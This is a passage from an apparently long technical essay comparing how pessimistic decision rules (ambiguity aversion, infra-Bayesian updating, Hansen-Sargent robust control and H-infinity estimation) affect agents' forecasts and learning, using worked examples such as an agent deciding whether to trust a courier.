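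Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, added *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of options whose odds are unknown, to that equilibrium concept. The maximin rule is the extreme case of this aversion. In one of their examples, players from two large populations meet in random pairs, and each player either stops or continues. Anyone who stops gets 1. A player who continues while the other stops gets 2. If both continue, each picks heads or tails, and whether the picks match determines which player gets 4 and which gets 0. Players see only their own payoffs, so a player who stops learns nothing about the others.

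Suppose everyone stops. Any player who continued would then get 2 for certain. But suppose a player wrongly believes that the others all continue, and thinks it equally likely that they all pick heads or all pick tails. The value this player puts on continuing is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4^{1/\alpha} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{4}{2^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures ambiguity aversion. A player with $\alpha = 1$ has none and values continuing at 2. This player continues, receives 2 instead of the expected 4 or 0, and discovers the mistake. A player with $\alpha = 3$ values continuing at 0.5, stops, and never finds out. As $\alpha$ grows, the value approaches 0, which is the worst case.

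Both players make the same forecasts. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, ambiguity aversion doesn't distort the forecasts directly, but affects only whether the players collect the evidence that would correct those forecasts.

Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which players can observe their own payoffs. As ambiguity aversion increases, every self-confirming equilibrium remains one, and new ones can appear. Players learn the average payoff of their usual option from long experience, so ambiguity aversion lowers only the value they place on untried options.

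In the courier example, an expected-payoff agent that looks only one job ahead goes alone if its weight on model B, in which the courier is unreliable, is above about 83%. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ goes alone if that weight is 5% or more. Either agent can get stuck going alone, but the pessimistic one does so on much weaker suspicion.

A player in the stopping game could escape by committing to a coin toss between heads and tails, which yields 2 on average whatever the others do. Battigalli and colleagues rule this out because an ambiguity-averse player may not want to follow the coin once it has landed. A program could be built to follow it, but this wouldn't help the courier agent. Under model B, tossing a coin between relying and going alone yields 0.45, less than the 0.5 from always going alone.

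A little evidence suggests that people's attitudes to ambiguity affect how much they trust others. In *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, 37 people chose between gambles that measured their attitudes to risk and ambiguity, then decided how much of $10 to entrust to each of six partners, whose reliability they could learn only by playing. People with more tolerance for ambiguity behaved more prosocially. The sample is small, and players could entrust as little as $1, so even a cautious person could test a partner cheaply.

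### The hot stove effect

A learner can also get stuck avoiding an option without any aversion to ambiguity. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that learning itself can produce behaviour that looks risk-averse, because learners repeat what has worked. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A learner that overestimates an option tries it again and corrects the error, but a learner that underestimates it stays away, so the error persists.

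Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, and otherwise only once more. The expected average of all the learner's payoffs is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more payoffs pull an initial average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while a single payoff pulls an initial average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3.

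Bayesian learners do better because they take sample size into account. Denrell proves that their average belief equals the average of the prior, no matter how their early results affect how much they sample. But if the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed, and better early results lead to more sampling, most of these learners still end up with beliefs below that average, offset by a minority with higher estimates.

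For example, suppose one courier in ten is unreliable, and many expected-payoff agents each start with the correct 10% weight on model B. An agent that suffers two sabotages in its first two jobs raises this weight to 99% and goes alone from then on. This happens to about one in 2,500 agents with a reliable courier, and such an agent then forecasts a 59% chance of sabotage forever, when the true chance is 2%. But 99% of the agents that quit after two sabotages have an unreliable courier, so as a group their forecasts are accurate.

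In each of these examples, avoidance preserves a false belief but doesn't create it. The player in the stopping game held the belief from the start, and the courier agent acquired it through bad luck. Refusing to rely on someone produces no data about that person, so it can't lower the estimate. Avoidance can still make a group of agents that simply average their past results too negative overall, because it leaves their unlucky errors in place while further trials correct the lucky ones.

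The trust experiment is likewise evidence that lopsided feedback preserves cynicism, not that it creates it. Participants who got no feedback were also cynical, so they must have held their low estimates before the experiment. Those estimates could have come from a lifetime of lopsided experience, if people learn by simple averaging, or from stories about other people's bad experiences.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting

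The experiment suggests giving the agent evidence about people whether or not it chooses to trust them. In a formal counterpart, Battigalli and colleagues prove that every self-confirming equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium if players observe their own payoffs and what they can learn about others doesn't depend on their own choices. This holds even for maximin players, because in the long run they learn the average payoff of every option, including the ones they never choose, and so have no ambiguity left to avoid.

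The courier agent could get such evidence from the courier's record with other customers. Three successful deliveries to other people would lower the agent's forecast of sabotage from 7.8% to about 2.4%, at no risk to the agent. If the courier were unreliable, the record would probably raise the forecast instead. The designer can get this benefit without making the agent less pessimistic.

The records have to be representative, and they may not be. Denrell points out that consumers review the products they buy and avoid products with bad reviews, so bad reviews last longer than good ones. Records from other customers can therefore have the same bias as the agent's own experience. The courier might also treat other customers differently.

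People may also change their behaviour in response to being trusted or distrusted. According to Psychologie Aktuell, Fetchenhauer and colleagues predicted that in a follow-up study with repeated games, both trust and trustworthiness would decline if players learned nothing about each other, and rise if they learned how trustworthy the others were. If that is right, prolonged distrust could make people less reliable. A forecast of bad behaviour would then become accurate, so evidence alone wouldn't correct it.

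### From people to designed agents

The mathematical results apply to any person or program that meets their assumptions. The percentages from the experiments are a much weaker guide to AI agents, because people don't decide whom to trust by considering the worst case. They don't even follow their own forecasts closely. In the two early studies that Dunning and colleagues describe, participants also stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would gamble $5 to win $10, which averaged 62% and 75%. By their own estimates and thresholds, only 30% of participants should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did.

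Dunning and colleagues think people feel obliged to trust because refusing would insult the partner. In another experiment, they had the partner toss a coin instead of choosing whether to return the money. Trust fell from 67% to 44%, although the odds were slightly better. People who feel this obligation keep gathering evidence about strangers even when they expect few to return the money. A maximin agent has no such obligation unless a designer adds one, so its mistakes would probably last longer than those in the experiments.

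Some people may also refuse to trust because they dislike being betrayed. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a study by Aimone and colleagues in which participants trusted 63% of the time when a computer generated the partner's decision and 49% when a person made it. The review also cites contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning. A person's refusal to trust is therefore weak evidence that they thought the partner was unlikely to honor that trust.

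Whether a designed agent develops the downward bias also depends on how it learns. Denrell shows that the bias affects learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff. Many reinforcement learning programs learn this way, so they are prone to the hot stove effect even if nobody has made them pessimistic. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior is not biased on average, although bad luck can still mislead it.

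Language models might instead pick up human cynicism by copying it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen favoured options that other people had reportedly chosen, even when the prompt made clear that the choices didn't reflect those people's actual preferences. They studied economic biases, not distrust. But if a model did learn from human writing that strangers are unreliable, its error wouldn't come from avoiding people, and giving it more chances to trust them wouldn't necessarily correct it.

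## Updating on evidence in infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter's agent may lack evidence if it avoids the courier, but it updates on the evidence it has by Bayes' rule, which takes no account of what is at stake. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, replaces Bayes' rule with an update rule that includes the agent's payoffs. The same observation can therefore change the agent's beliefs in different ways, depending on what the agent stood to gain. Kosoy and Appel published the theory's foundations online in 2020, as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

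### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Appel wanted guarantees for an agent whose list of world models doesn't include the true one. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no list the agent can compute with will include an exact model of it. Cohen and Hutter's convergence results don't apply to such an agent, and if it is Bayesian, it can become confident in a wrong model.

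Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. A Bayesian world model has to give probabilities for the other bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave them open because it is a set of probability distributions, in this case all those that make every second bit zero. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. For a single event, such as sabotage by the courier, the set is a range of probabilities, say 2% to 60%. Uncertainty without assigned probabilities, such as uncertainty about where in that range the true probability lies, is called *Knightian uncertainty*.

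The agent has a prior over these hypotheses. To rate a policy, it finds the policy's lowest expected payoff within each hypothesis, then averages these worst cases using the prior:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in H_i} V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here $H_i$ is a hypothesis, $\zeta_i$ is its prior weight, and $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ under distribution $\mu$. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst distribution after the agent has chosen a policy. Like Nature in Wald's theory, Murphy is a figure of speech, and the agent doesn't have to believe Murphy exists.

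### What the minimum is for

One objection to planning for the worst case is that anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but no sensible person chooses a plan by how well it would work if they did. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent doesn't plan for the worst conceivable case, because it has a prior over hypotheses. On this reading, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. For example, a hypothesis can include a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that the bound holds and plan accordingly.

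Whether the agent can learn from evidence depends on the hypothesis. If the courier's chance of sabotage is unknown but the same for every job, the agent can estimate it from past deliveries. If the chance can change arbitrarily from one job to the next, past deliveries don't help the agent predict the next one. An agent with only this second hypothesis would plan for 60% every time, however many deliveries went well.

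Some very bad possibilities have no effect on the agent's choices. The discussion published with Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction considers an agent that assigns 95% probability to an ordinary gambling game and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, every action has the same worst case, so the agent chooses as if only the gambling game were possible. A forecast should still account for the meteor, which has a probability between 0 and 5% if the ordinary hypothesis rules it out.

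Defenders justify taking the minimum because it provides a guarantee. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and it cares enough about the distant future, then in any world that fits one of them, it will do about as well as the highest worst-case payoff it could achieve under that hypothesis, or better. It would have no such guarantee if it assumed the best about everything the hypothesis leaves open.

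This guarantee covers payoffs, not predictions. Suppose an agent scores a point for each digit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and the only true hypothesis on its list is that every fourth digit is 1. The agent is guaranteed about a quarter of the points, since Murphy could make all its other guesses wrong. If the remaining digits are all 0, an agent that always guesses 0 gets three quarters of the points. It satisfies the guarantee even though it is wrong about every digit that the hypothesis covers. Kosoy doesn't consider this a flaw, because the point of the theory is to achieve goals, but it would be a serious flaw in an agent that people consulted for its predictions.

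Critics also complain that people don't reason this way. Someone who can't control part of a situation usually expects some good luck along with the bad. This matters for AI systems meant to infer people's values from their actions. Suppose a system observes a person relying on the courier and assumes that the person follows the maximin rule over models A and B. Relying has a worst-case payoff of 0.40, so the system concludes that going alone is worth at most 0.40 to this person. If the person instead maximises expected payoff, going alone could be worth anything up to 0.922.

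A related worry is that if an agent serves people and treats their preferences as part of the unknown environment, it would plan for the least convenient preferences that the evidence allows. It is unclear whether such an agent would study people to learn what they prefer. Ruling out possible preferences can only raise its worst-case expected utility, but an agent that plans for the least favourable findings may expect to gain nothing from studying them.

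### The update rule

Kosoy and Appel first tried using sets of ordinary probability distributions, but couldn't find a good way to update them. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keep the whole set. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, an agent that updates this way can abandon an earlier plan even when the plan already allowed for everything that has happened.

They therefore replaced each distribution with a pair $(m, b)$. The first part, $m$, is a *measure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total doesn't have to be 1. The second part, $b$, is a number called the *offset*. At the start, $m$ is an ordinary distribution and $b$ is zero. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the core of the update in a form equivalent to this:

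$$(m,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(m L,\ \ b + m((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

$L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the payoff from each history. The first part of the new pair is the share of $m$ that fits the observation. The update doesn't rescale that share, so a model that gave the observation a low probability ends up with a small total. The second part is the old offset plus the expected payoff from the histories the observation ruled out.

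A final step shifts and rescales all the pairs by the same amounts, so that a sure payoff of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. If there is only one pair, this step removes the offset and the result is Bayes' rule. With two or more pairs, the offsets usually differ, so no single shift can remove them all.

### The same evidence with different payoffs

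Suppose an agent may observe a signal. If it does, it tries a project that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it doesn't, it receives a fixed payoff. Its only hypothesis contains two models, P1 and P2, and their weighted averages. The averages can be left out because none of them gives a lower value than both P1 and P2.

| | P1 | P2 | Worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the signal | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
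| Probability of success after the signal | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Expected payoff if the other branch pays 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | P1 |
| Expected payoff if the other branch pays 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 | P2 |

If the branch without the signal pays 0, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 under P1 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 under P2, so P1 is the worst-case model. If that branch pays 1, the expected payoff rises by 0.5 to 0.70 under P1 and by 0.1 to 0.37 under P2, so P2 is the worst-case model. The worst-case model switches from P1 to P2 when that branch's payoff passes 0.175.

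When the other branch is worthless, the signal is good news. P1 is then worse because it makes the signal rarer, which outweighs the project's better prospects under P1. P2 is worse when the other branch pays 1, because the signal is then bad news and P2 makes it common.

Now suppose the agent has seen the signal. P1 still gives a 40% chance of success and P2 still gives 30%, whatever the payoff in the other branch, but the agent's updated beliefs depend on that payoff. If the other branch's payoff is 0, the updated P1 never gives a higher value than P2 for any payoffs from success and failure between 0 and 1. The agent therefore chooses exactly like a Bayesian who believes success is 40% likely. If the other branch's payoff is 1, P2 always gives the lowest value, and the agent chooses exactly as if success were 30% likely.

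A designer who reports the probability the agent acts on would thus report 40% or 30%, depending on a payoff the agent can no longer receive. This fails the payoff test, since the evidence and the action are the same in both cases. The designer can avoid this by calculating a probability from each pair without using payoffs. Dividing the part of $m$ in which the project succeeds by the total of $m$ gives 40% for P1 and 30% for P2.

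That works only if both pairs are still there. In infra-Bayesian theory, two sets of pairs count as the same belief if they always give the same worst-case values, so a program could save memory by deleting a pair that can never again determine the minimum. In this example, it would delete P2 in one case and P1 in the other, and nobody could recover the lost forecast from what remained.

Payoffs also affect the weights on whole hypotheses. Bayes' rule needs a single probability for the observation, which a set of distributions doesn't give. The infra-Bayesian rule instead uses how much is at stake after the observation, which is the hypothesis's worst-case value if the agent gets 1 after the observation minus its worst-case value if the agent gets 0. For a hypothesis with only one distribution, this difference is the ordinary probability. For the set containing P1 and P2, it is 0.5 if the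 agent gets 0 on the other branch and 0.9 if the agent gets 1 there.

Suppose the agent started with weights of 50% each on this set and a rival hypothesis, a single distribution that gave the signal a probability of 0.6. After the signal, the weight on the set is 0.5/1.1 ≈ 45% in the first case and 0.9/1.5 = 60% in the second. A forecast that used only these updated weights and ignored Murphy's choice within each hypothesis would therefore still depend on payoffs.

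### Why the plan needs the other branch

Kosoy and Appel include payoffs in the update to achieve *dynamic consistency*. An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it prefers one of two plans that differ only after some observation, it still prefers that plan after making the observation.

To see why this requires payoffs, suppose the agent can refuse the project after the signal and take a sure 0.35 instead. Before it knows whether the signal will appear, its two plans have these worst-case values:

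| | Try the project | Take 0.35 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other branch pays 0 | 0.20 | 0.175 | Try the project |
| The other branch pays 1 | 0.37 | 0.415 | Take 0.35 |

The best plan depends on what the other branch pays. Once the signal has appeared, the agent faces the same choice with the same evidence in both cases, so a rule that ignored the other branch would give the same answer in both and contradict the agent's plan in one of them. For example, an agent that applied Bayes' rule to P1 and P2 separately would calculate a worst case of 30%, which is less than 0.35, and would always take the sure payment. The infra-Bayesian agent acts on 40% in the first case and 30% in the second, so it sticks to its plan in both.

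A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem. If it starts with equal weights on P1 and P2, a payoff of $g$ in the other branch adds $0.3g$ to the value of both plans, so it can't affect which plan is better. The payoff matters to the infra-Bayesian agent because that agent compares plans by their worst models, and the payoff can change which model is worst.

Kosoy also wants agents to cope with situations in which something predicts their behaviour. In one problem described on AXRP, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, however, the agent has a reason to pay only if it still considers what would have happened after tails.

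The theory also uses payoffs to remove possibilities from consideration. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Kosoy and Appel let the hypothesis include worlds where the prediction is wrong, but give the agent an infinite payoff in those worlds. Murphy never picks them, so the agent acts as if the predictor couldn't be wrong, and takes one box. A forecast read off the worst-case model would give the predictor no chance of making a mistake because of the infinite payoff, rather than because of the predictor's record.

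Dynamic consistency may not be worth this much trouble in every application. As Kosoy points out on AXRP, an agent with ordinary sets of distributions could choose its entire policy in advance and then follow it. It wouldn't need to update to act. Its designer could apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and use the results only for forecasting. In the example, this would give a range of 30% to 40% regardless of the payoffs. But choosing a policy in advance means working out what to do in every possible situation, which is rarely feasible in a complicated world.

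### Forecasting from sets without payoffs

*Forecasting using incomplete models*, an earlier paper (Kosoy, 2017), shows that using sets of distributions doesn't by itself make forecasts depend on payoffs. It describes a forecaster that watches an endless sequence of observations and takes no actions. The forecaster has a list of *incomplete models*, each a convex set of distributions, like the hypotheses above. After each observation, it gives a single probability distribution over the rest of the sequence.

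Kosoy proves that, given a list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. Suppose each odd-numbered observation copies the one before it, while the even-numbered observations follow no pattern that the forecaster knows. If the list includes this copying rule, the forecaster comes to give the rule a probability close to 1. This holds however complicated the even-numbered observations are, even if an opponent who sees the forecasts chooses them.

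The proof treats the forecast as a set of prices in an imaginary betting market. For each incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that make money if the model is true and the prices don't fit it. Kosoy shows that there are always prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. If the prices kept violating a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the violations must die away.

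The payoffs of these bets serve only to correct the forecast. The method doesn't refer to what an agent wants, so the payoff test has nothing to change. The forecaster also doesn't lean towards bad outcomes. If one of its models specifies only that each delivery has between a 2% and a 60% chance of sabotage, and this is true, the forecasts will end up within that range or arbitrarily close to it. The theorem doesn't determine where in the range they will settle, and nothing pushes them towards 60%.

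The result has limits when applied to a real agent's forecasts. Kosoy proves that the forecaster exists but doesn't consider how much computing it would need. The convergence is also weaker than in Cohen and Hutter's lemma. It covers a limited stretch of the future, whose length depends on how the designer chooses to measure the distance between forecasts. And because the forecaster doesn't act, the theorem doesn't cover what would follow the actions an agent avoids.

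Diffractor and Vanessa discuss this paper to explain why they needed a new theory. It handled only sequence prediction, and they wanted to handle environments that respond to an agent's actions. They brought payoffs into the update when they moved from predicting to acting. A designer who wanted both could in principle run a separate forecaster alongside an infra-Bayesian planner, although the forecaster would need some way to learn about untried actions.

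### What a working program stores and outputs

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, in which its choices don't change the situations it faces later. Most of their tests use *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a random reward.

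The program stores a finite set of pairs, each with a scaled measure and an offset, and a *world model* that specifies how to represent the measures and derive predictions from them. It keeps only the pairs that can determine a worst case. For a bandit, it also records how often it has picked each arm and how often that arm gave a reward. Each measure is a weighted list of possible reward probabilities, and the program uses the record of past rewards to reweight them just as Bayes' rule would.

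At each step, the program calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, selects the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. After the observation, it updates the pairs, using the agent's own reward function as $g$. It therefore outputs a policy and an action, but no probability. A designer could calculate a prediction from each stored measure. But where the program represents Knightian uncertainty, it pools the sets without weights, so it has no weights for averaging those predictions into one forecast.

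When Aryal and colleagues gave the program a single pair, its choices and losses in four bandit problems exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent. The theory predicts this, because with only one pair there is no minimum to take and the offset has no effect.

In another test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, in a way unknown to the agent. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always picks the second, whatever rewards it sees. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because past rewards might be bait.

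Cohen and Hutter's worst-case model eventually becomes accurate about the actions the agent actually takes, but the infra-Bayesian one may not. The second arm could give a reward 75% of the time for a thousand steps, and the worst-case model would still put the chance of a reward on the next step at 40%. The agent could correctly treat 40% as a floor, but it would be a poor forecast for an arm that the agent picks every time.

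The program does learn in a third test, where one of two arms gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a chance of losing 1,000. The program has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it did as well as a Bayesian agent given this figure. When only 1% were risky, its median *regret*, the expected reward it lost compared with an agent told which world it was in, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. The program stores no probability that the world is risky, so its caution doesn't come from a high estimate of the risk.

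## Forecasts distorted on purpose in robust control

Engineers and economists who use robust control deliberately put payoffs into the forecast, whereas in infra-Bayesianism payoffs enter the agent's beliefs as a side effect of keeping its plans consistent. They give an ordinary planner a forecast that is worse for it than the evidence supports. The resulting controller still works tolerably well if its model of the world is somewhat wrong.

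### Planning as if the future were known

The method builds on a shortcut that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil published in the 1950s. The shortcut applies when payoffs are quadratic, the world changes linearly and random shocks follow a normal distribution. The planner can first solve its problem as if it knew the future, which gives a formula for the best action in terms of future events. It then forecasts those events and puts the forecast into the formula. This property is called *certainty equivalence* because the planner acts as it would if its forecast were certain.

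For example, suppose a delivery firm must book $u$ hours of driving before it knows tomorrow's demand, $z$ hours. Its payoff is $-(z-u)^2 - u^2$, so it loses both from booking the wrong amount and from booking at all. If it knew $z$, it would book $z/2$. It expects a demand of 10, so it books 5. If demand has a variance of 4, the firm's expected payoff falls from −50 to −54, but 5 is still the best booking.

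The payoffs appear only in the first step and the model of demand only in the second, so this kind of agent automatically passes the payoff test. If driving becomes more expensive, the firm books fewer hours but still expects a demand of 10.

### Adding an opponent to the forecasting step

Suppose the firm doesn't fully trust its model of demand, which Hansen and Sargent call the *approximating model*. They show that wanting protection against the model's errors changes the forecasting step but not the first step. In the new forecasting step, an imaginary opponent adds a shift $w$ to the random shock that drives demand, and incurs a penalty of $\theta w^2/2$ for doing so. The opponent chooses $w$ to minimize the sum of the firm's payoff and this penalty. A low $\theta$ means a small penalty for distortion, which makes the firm very cautious, while an infinite $\theta$ gives the ordinary forecast.

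Hansen and Sargent show that the agent takes the same actions whether the opponent chooses its shifts period by period, in response to the agent, or commits to a complete plan for them at the start. This equivalence keeps the two steps separate. If the opponent commits first, the agent can treat the shifts as a fact about the world and solve an ordinary planning problem with a different law of motion.

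With a variance of 1 and $\theta = 11$, the opponent raises expected demand from 10 to 11 hours. It pushes demand up because the firm books less than it expects to need, so extra demand increases its loss. The firm still books half of its forecast, so it now books 5.5 hours.

Noise now affects the decision. The opponent's shift enters demand through the same channel as the random shock, so the opponent can move demand further when the process is noisier. If the standard deviation of demand doubles from 1 to 2, the distorted forecast rises to about 15.7 and the firm books 7.9 hours. An ordinary planner would book 5 hours in both cases.

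The same two steps explain the behaviour of Hansen and Sargent's consumer who distrusts a forecast of future income. The consumer spends a fixed share of the sum of current wealth and expected future income. Distrust lowers the income forecast but leaves the share unchanged. When the model is fitted to postwar US data, the gap between actual consumption and the level at which the consumer would want nothing more shrinks by an expected 0.24% per period. Without the distrust, the gap would stay constant on average.

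If the approximating model is right, this consumer's income keeps exceeding the distorted forecast on average. Nothing in this setup corrects the forecast, because the distortion isn't an estimate of anything and so the higher income isn't evidence against it. Cohen and Hutter's worst-case model, by contrast, eventually becomes accurate about the agent's actual behaviour.

### Three forecasts from the same evidence

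The effect of payoffs on the forecast is easiest to see with a single period and no decision. Suppose an agent will receive $b$ times $z$, and the approximating model says that $z$ is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the opponent shifts the mean to $w$, the expected payoff plus the penalty is

$$b\,w + \frac{\theta}{2}w^2$$

This is lowest where $b + \theta w = 0$, so the worst-case shift is $w = -b/\theta$. With $\theta = 2$, the agent's forecasts are as follows.

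| Payoff | Shift in the mean of $z$ | Probability that $z$ is below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No stake ($b = 0$) | 0 | 15.9% |
| $b = 1$ | −0.5 | 30.9% |
| $b = 2$ | −1 | 50.0% |
| $b = -1$ | +0.5 | 6.7% |

The evidence about $z$ is the same in every row. The forecast fails the payoff test by design, since changing the payoff from $z$ to $-z$ changes the probability of the same event from 30.9% to 6.7%. It also fails when the designer varies the degree of pessimism, since lowering $\theta$ from 2 to 1 with $b = 1$ doubles the shift.

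The $w^2/2$ in the penalty is the *relative entropy* of the shifted distribution, which is the average amount by which the data would favour it over the original, on a logarithmic scale, if the shifted distribution were true. The penalty is therefore larger for distortions that would be easier to detect. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, show that the best distortion reweights outcomes by the same exponential formula that reweighted the two models of the courier, with $\theta$ in place of $\xi$. When the payoff is $bz$, this gives exactly the shift of $-b/\theta$, so the opponent gains nothing from also changing the shape of the distribution.

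A designer still has to choose $\theta$. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use *detection error probabilities* to limit robustness to a plausible amount. A detection error probability is the chance that a statistician, given some data, misjudges whether the approximating model or the worst-case model produced them. For the shift of −0.5, it is about 16% with 16 past values of $z$, and 0.6% with 100. An agent with 100 observations would have little reason to guard against a shift that large.

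The error probability also depends on the size of the stake. With $b = 2$ and $\theta = 2$, the shift is −1, and the error probability with 16 observations is only 2.3%. A designer who wanted to keep it at 16% would raise $\theta$ to 4, which brings the shift back to −0.5. So calibrating $\theta$ separately for each problem can stop the distortion from growing with the stakes, but its direction would still depend on the payoffs.

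### Estimating what the agent can't see

Controllers often have to estimate the present as well as predict the future, because their sensors are noisy. The standard tool is the *Kalman filter*. It predicts what the sensor should read, compares this with the actual reading, and adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the difference. That fraction, the *gain*, depends on how noisy the sensor is and how much the world changes between readings. The calculation doesn't include payoffs, so controllers with different goals can use the same Kalman filter.

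*State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) derives the corresponding estimator for a worst-case controller. *H∞ control* (pronounced "H infinity") assigns no probabilities to disturbances. It guarantees that the total size of the errors stays below $\gamma$ times the total size of the disturbances, whatever the disturbances are, so a smaller $\gamma$ is a stricter guarantee.

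Consider a vehicle that is supposed to stay on a line. Its distance from the line changes only through steering and outside pushes, and a noisy sensor measures that distance. For this vehicle, the H∞ estimate $\hat{x}$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{\hat{x}} = u + \hat{w} + K(y - \hat{x})$$

where $u$ is the steering, $y$ is the sensor reading and $K$ is the gain. The term $\hat{w}$ is an estimate of the worst push the vehicle could be receiving. A Kalman filter has the same form but without $\hat{w}$, and usually with a different gain.

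Both $\hat{w}$ and $K$ depend on what the designer wants to control. If the pushes and the sensor noise are equally strong and $\gamma = 3$, Doyle and colleagues' formulas give these values:

| Cost of distance relative to steering effort | Kalman gain | H∞ gain | Worst push when the estimate is 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.12 metres per second |
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.24 metres per second |

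The assumed push is always away from the line, the direction that does the most harm. Doubling the penalty on distance doubles the assumed push, even though the sensor has provided no new information. Two controllers with different penalties would therefore report different positions after identical readings. The difference disappears as $\gamma$ grows. With $\gamma = 10$ and a penalty of 2, the gain is 1.04 and the push is 0.02.

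Doyle and colleagues point out that ordinary estimation depends "only trivially" on which quantity the designer wants to estimate, because the designer can estimate the state once and calculate everything else from it. In H∞ estimation, the choice of quantity affects the whole estimator. They interpret their controller as estimating the best steering action in the presence of the worst-case push, not the vehicle's position, so $\hat{x}$ wasn't designed to be read as a position. To get an ordinary position estimate, the designer can run a Kalman filter on the same sensor readings.

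### When the ordinary posterior is enough

A robust controller doesn't always need a special estimator. In their paper on commitment, Hansen and Sargent assume that the agent and the opponent both fix their plans at the start. In linear-quadratic problems, the agent can then still summarise everything it has seen with its ordinary posterior if two conditions hold: the hidden quantity doesn't appear directly in the agent's payoffs, and the opponent's penalties count equally at all dates, even if the agent discounts later payoffs.

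A trader would meet the first condition if their profit depended on a visible price and a hidden trend mattered only because it affected future prices. The trader could then estimate the trend with an ordinary Kalman filter and apply all the pessimism to the prices.

The worst-case model's probabilities for the trend can still differ from the posterior. Today's trend affects future prices, so distorting the prices usually also changes the probability of each possible trend. Hansen and Sargent showed that the agent doesn't need those distorted probabilities to act. A designer who wants a forecast of the trend should therefore take it from the filter, not the worst-case model.

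If the hidden quantity does affect payoffs, the estimate itself changes. Suppose the vehicle's true distance from the line is hidden, and the agent's loss in each period is half the square of that distance. The Kalman filter gives an estimate of 1 metre with variance 1. With $\theta = 2$, the distorted estimate after the first period is 2 metres with variance 2.

The agent has already suffered the loss that caused this distortion, but the distortion carries over into the next period because the opponent chose one worst-case model for the whole plan, including the part that is now over. For much the same reason, the infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs depend on payoffs it can no longer receive.

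Under the second condition, the pessimism fades if the agent discounts payoffs but not penalties, because the penalty for a distortion grows relative to its effect on discounted payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.95, a distortion that starts at −0.5 shrinks to about −0.18 after 20 periods. Hansen and Sargent sometimes want the pessimism to last, and in other work they discount the penalties too. The agent's beliefs about hidden quantities are then no longer consistent over time.

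### Whether the distorted forecast is a belief

Economists disagree about what the distorted forecast means. Hansen and Sargent treat it as a by-product of ranking options, as in the courier example. *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a consumer with two models of US consumption growth. Under one, growth in one quarter is little help in predicting later growth. Under the other, slow changes in growth can last for a long time. The consumer can't tell the models apart using data from 1948 to 2009.

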